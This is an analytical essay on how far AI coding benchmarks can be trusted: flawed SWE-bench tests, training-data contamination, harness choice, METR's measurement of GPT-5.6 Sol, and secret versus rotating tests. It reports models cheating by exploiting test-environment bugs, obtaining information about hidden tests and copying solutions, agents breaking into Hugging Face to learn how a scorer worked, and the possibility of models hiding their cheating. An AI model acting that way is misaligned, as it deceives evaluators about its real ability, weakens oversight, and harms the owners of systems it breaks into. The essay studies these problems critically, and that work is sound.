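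Investors call Arena's ratings the most trusted measure of AI performance, but they have an interest in saying so. The companies' spending is better evidence that the data are useful to them. However, a developer may want to know what voters like even if the voters are poor judges.

The business also gives Arena a conflict of interest, since it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Bansal and Maini raised this concern about firms that sell both training data and evaluations, and suggested that evaluators disclose their financial interests. Unlike TRUSTe, Arena relies on public votes and lets outsiders inspect its ranking software and some of its data. But those data don't include the scores of variants that developers tested and never released, so outsiders can't measure how much developers gain from private testing. Arena could show part of the effect without revealing those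 scores by publishing two ratings for each released model, one from votes cast before its release and one from votes cast after.

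## Coding benchmarks and agents that exploit the grader

Coding benchmarks use a program to run a model's code and check what it does, whereas Chatbot Arena relies on voters, who often can't tell whether an answer is right. In SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, an AI model has to fix real bugs in real software, and bold type or a friendly tone doesn't raise its score. The score can still mislead, because a badly written test may fail good code, and a model may pass without working out the answer.

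### How SWE-bench marks a fix

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where users report faults in posts called issues and programmers submit changes to fix them. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 problems made from such issues in 12 projects, according to its website. The model gets the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

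The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. If a web shop charges the wrong postage to Norway, the first set would check postage to Norway and the second might check that postage to Sweden is still right. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

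The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, not other people's. One of them might put the new postage calculation in a function called "norway_rate" and write a test that requires that name. A model that fixes the postage equally well but picks another name would then fail.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to SWE-bench, the reviewers were supposed to ensure that the descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable. AI developers then quoted their Verified scores in successive model releases.

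### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the slowdown was due to the models or the benchmark. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

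| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem of the second kind, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description given to the model mentions one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed only the fault described and so failed the tests.

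The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 didn't pass consistently, and a problem with an unfair test is likely to be one of them. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. This is still more than the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Since o3 passed them consistently, their tests can't reject every answer, but some of the tests may accept wrong answers.

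OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to get details from the other model. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and another judge checked the worst cases to see whether GPT-5 had given too much away. For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini could do this given only a problem's identification number.

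The models had therefore seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI doesn't say how many, so nobody can use its results to work out a corrected score. A model that reproduces a fix when prompted may have been able to write one without having seen it in training.

### Scores above the ceiling

If the tests for the 82 flawed problems rejected every correct answer, a model could solve at most 418 of the 500 problems, or 83.6%. But on 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a table of results from the independent company's own testing, had 17 entries above that level. Claude Opus 5 led with 97%, or 485 problems. Even if it solved all the other 418, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had faulted.

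This doesn't prove that anything improper happened, because some of the flawed problems may be solvable. OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible". A test that requires a certain function name, for example, rejects most correct fixes, but a model may use the right name by chance or guess it from how the project names its other functions. If a model had a 30% chance on each flawed problem, its ceiling would rise to about 89%. The engineers may also have judged some of the problems too harshly, since all 82 had passed the 2024 expert review.

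A model seems unlikely to pass 67 of the 82 by guessing alone, and memory is an obvious alternative explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One concerned Django, a popular tool for building websites, and its tests required an option that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had this option. An experienced Django programmer might have known that too, so this doesn't prove that the model memorised the benchmark. But its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a fault in a company's private code, where it has no later version to remember.

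A model might also find the human solution during the test. Epoch AI therefore cuts off network access and removes all project history from after the issue.

Vals AI's results by difficulty have more than one possible explanation. GPT-5.5, in the company's standard set-up, solved 92% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes of work and 50% of the 42 rated at one to four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 97% and 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol could have done equally well on both groups by recalling the fixes, because remembering the fix for a long problem may be no harder than for a short one, or it could be good enough to solve nearly everything.

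In either case, differences in score near the ceiling are weak evidence of differences in skill. A model that scores 80.9% has solved about 405 problems. If these were all sound, only 13 sound problems would remain, and any large further gain would have to come from the flawed ones. Contamination could then reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose A solves 90% of the 418 sound problems and 10% of the flawed ones, while B solves 85% of the sound ones but has memorized enough to pass half of the flawed ones. B scores 79% and A scores 77%, although A is better at fixing code.

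Below the top of the range, the score probably still separates strong models from weak ones, since 82 doubtful problems can't explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54% and Claude Opus 5's 97%. But Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because so many score near the top.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI had advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had found much less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

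OpenAI withdrew the advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 tasks independently of the agents and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

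Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. For example, a test that checks the postage on only one small parcel will pass a fix that still gets large parcels wrong. The engineers chose weak tests like this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose them in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers counted about 180 that might reject a correct answer, which implies a ceiling of 75%. A score of 80.3% is about 36 tasks above that ceiling. As with Verified, the excess could come from good guesses, memory or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions.

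The scores behind the 57-point rise may not be comparable either. A model needs a harness, the software that lets it open files and run commands, and the choice of harness affects the score. In Vals AI's results for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in one harness and about 76% in two others. Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's own harness, according to the website Wombatech.

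Morph, which sells coding tools, reports that in mid-September 2026 the highest score in Scale AI's standard set-up was 61.5%, while the highest score any developer had reported for its own model was 89.9%. The two scores come from different models, so the harness can't explain the whole gap. But a developer who is free to choose the harness can try several and publish the best score, much as Meta could choose among its variants on Chatbot Arena.

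### Three answers to one question

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half of the time.

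In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as any gain from a bug in the test environment or from a strategy the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
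| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if METR leaves those attempts out. Its time horizon is therefore below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours otherwise.

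None of the methods shows what the model would have done if it had tried honestly. Counting cheats as failures assumes it would have solved none of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Excluding cheated attempts is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, its score on the remaining tasks will be too high. Excluding them also left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of METR's most informative long tasks.

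The first method makes sense for someone who wants working software, since a cheated task leaves the work undone. But it may understate how dangerous a model could be, because the model may be able to do more than it did in the test. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. The trend is weak evidence here because it can't rule out a sudden jump.

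The rate of detected cheating is an uncertain sign of a model's honesty. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, since this suggests OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If detected cheating fell from 20% of runs to 2% in a later model, that model might be more honest, or it might have learned to hide its cheating in the other 18% of runs. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less of this behaviour. Prompts and task instructions also affect the rate, so the effect of a change in wording could be mistaken for a change in the model.

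In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining the break-in was to learn how the test's scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### How much of the improvement was real

OpenAI wrote that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. That is plausible for models scoring near the benchmark's ceiling, but other evidence suggests that models got better at coding during this period.

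METR's lowest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, which doesn't count any success that METR recognised as cheating. That is still about four times as long as its estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The exact ratio is doubtful because the two models' ranges overlap slightly and METR may not have used the same tasks for both.

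Anthropic tested whether its Mythos Preview model led on three versions of SWE-bench because it had memorised answers. It estimated how likely each answer was to come from memory, removed the problems with suspicious answers for all models, and compared the scores again, using stricter and looser cutoffs for removal. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cutoff, as *Benchmark Contamination* summarises. This evidence is useful, though it comes from the model's developer. The check flags answers that resemble the original fix, so it could miss a model that remembers one required name and writes the rest itself.

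*How good is Mythos?* reports that the model was a month or two ahead of the general trend on many good benchmarks, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, where memorisation was a concern. Even if memorisation explained the whole difference, it would account for only one or two months of apparent progress. The model could also simply be better at that kind of task. But this comparison would not show whether memorisation had inflated the trend itself.

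SWE-bench Pro also has a private set taken from companies' own code, which models are much less likely to have seen in training. Muse Spark 1.1 raised the best score on that set from 47.1% to 51.5%, according to Morph. This modest rise is harder to attribute to memorization than a rise on public tasks.

### Hiding and changing the tests

These problems are a good reason to use private tests that change regularly. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives a less obvious reason, which applies even if nobody cheats or memorises anything. As in Wang and Huang's model, the argument starts with a developer who knows what the evaluator measures and neglects everything else.

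Suppose users care equally about whether code works, runs fast and resists hackers, but the evaluator can test only the first two. If the evaluator publishes the tests, the developer neglects security. But a developer who doesn't know what the tests cover, and thinks all three qualities are equally likely to be tested, will work on all three, so users get more secure code even though the evaluator never tests security.

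The benefit comes from the developer's mistaken belief that the evaluator may test security. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to users is at most 4B × d, where B is the most that two models can differ on any one task, and d measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from what users need. In the example, d is 0 for the mistaken developer and 1/3 for one who knows that the evaluator never tests security. The average loss can't exceed B anyway, so the bound adds no information once d reaches 1/4.

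Secrets also leak, as they do on Kaggle. In Truong and colleagues' model, developers even see the tasks themselves after each round. If the developer starts with the right beliefs, the loss after m tasks is at most 4B × m/(m + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter to users. An evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks per round, but this makes the scores noisier. The table assumes 400 relevant tasks and a standard deviation of 40 points across a model's task scores.

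| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | m/(m + N) after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 2% |
| 16 | about 10 points | 29% |
| 64 | about 5 points | 62% |

In the first row the guarantee still applies, but the score is almost useless to a buyer. In the other two rows the ratio is above a quarter, so the guarantee no longer applies. Users may not have lost anything yet, but the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

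The evaluator can recover by finding out what the test misses, for instance from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to cover it. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data on how 48 AI models answered the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The simulated evaluator started with tasks for only four of eight skills. The loss to users kept growing over 200 rounds if no tasks were added, but rose and then shrank if they were. It never exceeded about 0.006, whereas the value to users in the one-round simulations ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55. The harm from leakage may therefore build slowly in practice, but the simulation can't establish what real developers believe or how quickly they learn.

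Keeping tests secret doesn't protect a benchmark with a faulty grader. METR hid some of its tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about them in some runs. The weakness was in the environment around the tests, so new questions would not have prevented this.

Secrecy also makes a benchmark's faults harder to find. OpenAI could discover that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken because it could read the descriptions, the tests and the original fixes. If Scale AI's private set had the same faults, outsiders could not tell. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can be harder to audit and less accountable to the public. An evaluator could publish each set of tasks after retiring it, but anyone who had relied on a broken test would find out too late, and developers would learn what kinds of task the evaluator tends to choose.

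Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* accepts that hidden and changing tests are necessary but argues that replacing one test with another isn't enough. It recommends regular independent reviews of whether a benchmark still measures what it should, several evaluators with different incentives, and an expiry date after which a benchmark is invalid unless revalidated. An expiry date would have required a review of SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI chose to audit it. The article also claims that every metric inevitably decays under enough pressure. The ImageNet results give some reason to doubt this, because the ranking of models hardly changed after years of competition.

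Another option is to pay for better tasks and better marking. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write benchmarks for AI models, instead of taking tests from old projects. Its benchmark of professional work, GDPval, uses privately written tasks and trained human graders, an approach OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. SWE-bench's makers have moved to larger tasks with ProgramBench, released in May 2026, in which models write whole programs from scratch.

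The terms on which independent reviewers get access to a model can limit what the public learns. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. For that reason, METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.
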